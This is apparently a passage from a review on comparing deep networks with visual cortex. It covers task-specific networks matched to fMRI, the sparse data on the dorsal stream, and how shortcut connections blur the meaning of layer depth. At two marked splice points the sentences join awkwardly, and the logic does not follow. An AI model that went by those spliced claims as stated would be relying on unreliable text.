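The visual system also has parallel pathways that may serve different purposes. In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) compared fMRI from 16 people with 18 networks that had the same main design and training pictures but different tasks. Networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding edges, best matched early visual areas. Those trained to judge three-dimensional structure best matched dorsal areas, and those trained to recognise scenes or objects best matched ventral ones. The researchers used only the last two layers of the part that all the networks had in common, so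 early visual areas matched deep layers when the network's task was simple. Differences between areas that appear as differences in depth on a best-layer curve may therefore come partly from what each area is for.

There is also less evidence about the dorsal stream, because few studies have recorded its neurons while animals viewed natural scenes (*STSBench*).

Shortcuts between layers make a layer's number an unclear guide to the order of processing. A feature found at layer 20 of a transformer or a ResNet may have been there since layer 2, and deleting a middle layer often does little harm. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) found signs that shortcuts also affect how closely a network follows the brain's order. Among 29 image networks, those that recognised objects more accurately tended to follow it less closely. When the researchers altered the designs, they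 found that a single path without shortcuts or branches was important for a brain-like order, as were units that combine information from a wide area of the picture.
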